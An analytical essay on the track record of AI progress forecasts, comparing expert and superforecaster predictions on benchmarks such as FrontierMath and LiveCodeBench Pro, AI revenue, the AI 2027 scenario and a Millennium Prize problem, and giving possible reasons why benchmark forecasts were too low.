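In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The tournament is therefore weak evidence that AI experts understand AI better than superforecasters do. Like the climate experts, they may just have been more optimistic about their own field, and AI happened to progress quickly.

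### LEAP and FrontierMath

LEAP has surveyed its members regularly since the summer of 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. Of the 277 who answered the second survey, 97 worked in policy and 63 were computer scientists. The institute recruited people policymakers would be likely to consult, including some from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 people on its recruitment lists took part. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the institute reweights the answers to make up for this, and that doing so leaves the main results unchanged. The institute pays members partly for accuracy.

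By September 2026, the record score on FrontierMath was 94%, already above the median forecasts for the end of 2030, which were 75% among the experts and 50% among the public. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030. Todd, a member of the panel, had forecast 97% for 2030, higher than most, but only 32% for the end of 2026.

Part of this error concerned what AI could already do. At the end of 2025, AI solved about 71% of the valid problems in the old version, while the published record was 40.7%. Within months of the survey, AI was close to the level the median expert had forecast for 2030, but the published scores didn't show this because the test was faulty. Someone who saw a score in the twenties or thirties and concluded that AI had a long way to go was reading the published evidence correctly.

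It is also too early to judge LEAP's 2030 forecasts as a group. A record score can't fall, so a forecast that is too low can be proven wrong years early, but an overestimate can't be identified until its date arrives. Any 2030 forecasts already known to be wrong must therefore be underestimates, even if half of the others turn out to be too high.

A LEAP question about AI's use at work shows that forecasters can appear to underestimate growth because of the starting figure they are given. Todd reports that most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. LEAP had given respondents a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper, so they were expecting AI's share to double. A later version of the paper put the share for November 2024 at between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the same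 series, the share grew by only about 40% from that midpoint, so the forecasters overestimated the growth even though their forecast of the final share was too low.

### Two scores for LiveCodeBench Pro

In LEAP's fourth survey, which closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the record on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported soon afterwards that GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. According to Todd, the record was 53% at the end of 2025.

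The two figures most likely differ because they come from different runs or models. GPT-5.2's 33% was five problems out of 15, and solving eight would give 53%. Alternatively, someone may have mixed up the benchmark's medium and hard problems, since the best model scored 53% on the medium ones and 0% on the hard ones when the benchmark came out earlier in 2025. The experts' forecast for 2026 was too low by either figure.

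It is hard to tell how much too low the forecast was, because luck strongly affects a score on only 15 problems. A model with a 14% chance of solving any given hard problem has about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15. But the record is the best of many results. If testers try four such models on each of four quarterly sets, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one model solves five problems on a set is 54%. So a record of 33% is quite possible even if no model would average more than 14% on such problems. A score of 53% would occur in fewer than one in 100 such series of 16 tests, so luck can't plausibly explain it.

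A reader of the institute's report noted that the four leading models before GPT-5.2 had each solved only one problem, but had solved three between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those AI had already solved, a smaller advance than the rise from 7% to 33% suggests. On a test this small, a forecast of the record score should be higher than a forecast of the best model's typical score.

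### A forecast about an unsolved problem

The second LEAP survey, in August and September 2025, asked when AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven mathematical problems, and people had solved one since the prizes began in 2000. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

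The two earlier figures almost exactly match a calculation from the human record. If solutions arrive at random at an average rate of one every 25 years, the chance of at least one is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The match may be a coincidence, but LEAP reports that many people with low forecasts cited the single solution in 25 years. They were using human mathematicians' rate to forecast something that would happen only if AI changed that rate.

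People with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. A different company solved it about 20 months after the statement. People with low forecasts tended to ignore such statements or dismiss them as corporate publicity. One expert quoted the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

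Some forecasts were low because of the prize rules. Nobody can receive a prize until at least two years after publication, and several respondents argued that this made an award by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible whatever AI could do, so their low forecasts are poor evidence that they underestimated AI.

The more than 1,000 researchers who answered a different survey in December 2024 were further off. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve a long-standing open problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

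### AI 2027 and a ranking of forecasters

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it by pace, where 1 means progress as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had a leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, six months after publication, so the pace was roughly two months divided by six, or about a third.

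Their overall figure of 65% depends on how they averaged. Averaging within categories first gave results between 58% and 66%, while averaging all individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures. The updated figure of about 75% comes from a preliminary July 2026 analysis of more data, not from the 75% mean above.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
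|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| METR's 80% time horizon | A trajectory from the scenario's timelines model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| The same, against the graph first published | A steeper trajectory, drawn in error | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The last two rows show the same progress measured against two versions of the forecast. Readers in 2025 saw the steeper line, so 0.66 is the fair grade for what the public was told, while 1.04 is the better test of the model behind the forecast. There is a strong case for keeping the exact forecast on file, together with the calculation that produced it.

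Forecasters can also use a pace to adjust the dates of later events. The scenario has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the transition runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect the transition later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they think growth in computing power and research staff will slow.

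Todd's comparison covers more forecasters. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the last 18 months of progress the most, that experts did somewhat better, and that only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what the company heads promised within six months took six to 18 months.

Superforecasters and experts differed only modestly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that the two groups mostly agreed, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress. On the time-horizon questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters were more optimistic than experts. Both groups made the same error, which mattered much more than the differences between them.

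The forecasting record of company heads is harder to check than that of panel members, who answered fixed questions. Company heads make many public statements, few of them with a date and a definition, and whoever compiles the list decides which ones count. Several have predicted that AI will reach or surpass human level between 2026 and 2029, and this claim, the most important one, has not yet resolved.

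Revenue is the clearest case in Todd's comparison because it has no ceiling and no faulty items. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027 forecast only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of the year, which he thinks may be too high.

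### Forecasts that were too high

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned questions for a Metaculus tournament that is the best test of whether forecasters underestimate AI in general. The tournament had 111 questions, due between six months and more than six years ahead, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto's review for Open Philanthropy checked where each result fell within the combined forecast.

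To check calibration, the reviewer finds the probability that each forecast gave to a result as low as the actual one or lower. A figure of 90% means the result was near the top of what forecasters expected, and 10% means it was near the bottom. If the forecasts are calibrated, these figures are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If forecasters underestimate progress, too many are high. Prieto reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress.

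Over all the questions, the figures showed no sign of bias. But the categories differed:

| Type of question | What forecasters did |
|---|---|
| Benchmark records | Underestimated progress |
| Computing power | Overestimated progress |
| Number of research papers | Overestimated progress |
| Economic indicators, such as technology companies' market value | Slightly overestimated, possibly by chance |

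The overestimates were often large. If forecasts are calibrated, four times as many results should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th. Among the forecasts that were too optimistic, more results fell below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th. None of the biggest overestimates or underestimates seemed to come from a paper that appeared just before the deadline, as Minerva did in Steinhardt's contest.

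Prieto sees problems with the obvious reading of these results, which is that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. The computing questions were mostly about supercomputers that run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on when conferences fall. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The revenue forecasts of 2025 and 2026 suggest that the pattern has since changed, because forecasters underestimated revenue, an economic indicator, by as much as they underestimated any benchmark.

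Other early results give little support for a general bias. A series of Metaculus questions from late 2019 and early 2020 showed no evidence of bias across its 34 resolved questions. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The tournament's forecasts made about two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than one year ahead, but both were only slightly better than chance.

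These scores use the forecast at the moment each question closed, which can make long-running questions look better predicted than they were early on. Barnett's question about the MATH record opened in December 2021 and closed on the day it resolved, 1 January 2025, with a median within half a point of the answer. Hypermind's 2021 forecast for mid-2025 was more than 40 points too low. Measuring how well people forecast several years ahead requires scoring their early forecasts.

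### Why benchmark forecasts were too low

**Expecting a return to the old pace.** Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, and he says that expecting a return to the old pace was a big reason for his early errors. The 2022 tournament offers some support, since simply extending the trend did better than most individual forecasters. But its forecasts for 2024 were made before that year's speed-up, so this can't be the whole explanation. Expecting a slowdown can also be right, as it was when Steinhardt forecast the 2023 record on MATH.

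**Thinking in percentage points.** The LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts allow a direct test of Todd's other explanation, that people add points when they should be adding log-odds. The leading models stood at about 7% when the median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030:

| Period | Expected rise per year in points | Expected rise per year in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2026 | 7 | 0.82 |
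| 2027 to 2030 | 5 | 0.28 |

The expected pace falls by about a third in percentage points and by two-thirds in log-odds. If the experts had kept to their first-year pace in log-odds, they would have forecast 81% for 2030 instead of 33%. Their answers look much more like a nearly straight line in percentage points, though a forecaster could have reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, and the starting figure rests on a single solved problem.

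This explanation works only for benchmarks with low scores. The MMLU record was already 67.5% in mid-2022, and from there a straight line in percentage points and one in log-odds stay close over a wide range of scores. Yet MMLU surprised the superforecasters more than MATH did. They seem to have expected language models to improve slowly on either scale.

**Choosing benchmarks whose scores are about to rise.** Organisers like to ask about new, hard and much-discussed benchmarks. Developers like to work on the same ones, so their scores may rise faster than those on a typical test. If so, forecasters could be right about AI as a whole and still underestimate the scores they are asked about. Prieto's results fit this explanation, because the underestimates were confined to benchmarks. The overestimates on video and robustness in Steinhardt's contest also fit, if researchers had indeed left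 those subjects to work on language models.

SWE-bench Verified does not fit this explanation well, because forecasts for 2025 were too high even though developers concentrated on it as much as on any test. Some respondents quoted in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* had expected that focus and may have allowed too much for it. An organiser could measure the effect by including 20 benchmarks drawn at random from a long list, dull ones included, in the same survey as 20 widely discussed ones.

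Many of the misses share a cause. Minerva and then GPT-4 account for much of the surprise on MATH and MMLU. Reasoning models, which began to appear in late 2024, account for the rises on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, the Olympiad gold and part of the growth in METR's time horizon. Counted this way, forecasters have missed two or three separate developments, each time by underestimating progress. That is too few to establish a consistent bias. If forecasters were equally likely to overestimate or underestimate progress, two or three misses would all fall in the same direction between a quarter and half of the time.

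A few large jumps would also explain why forecasts for the coming year have done better than longer ones. The two jumps, Minerva and o3, came about two and a half years apart. If jumps arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is 33% within a year and 86% within five. A forecaster who assumes ordinary progress will therefore be right in most single years but wrong over most five-year periods. Two jumps are far too few to estimate the rate reliably, but even at half that rate, the chance of at least one in five years would be 63%. The median forecast for 2030 should therefore include a jump, although the median forecast for next year need not.
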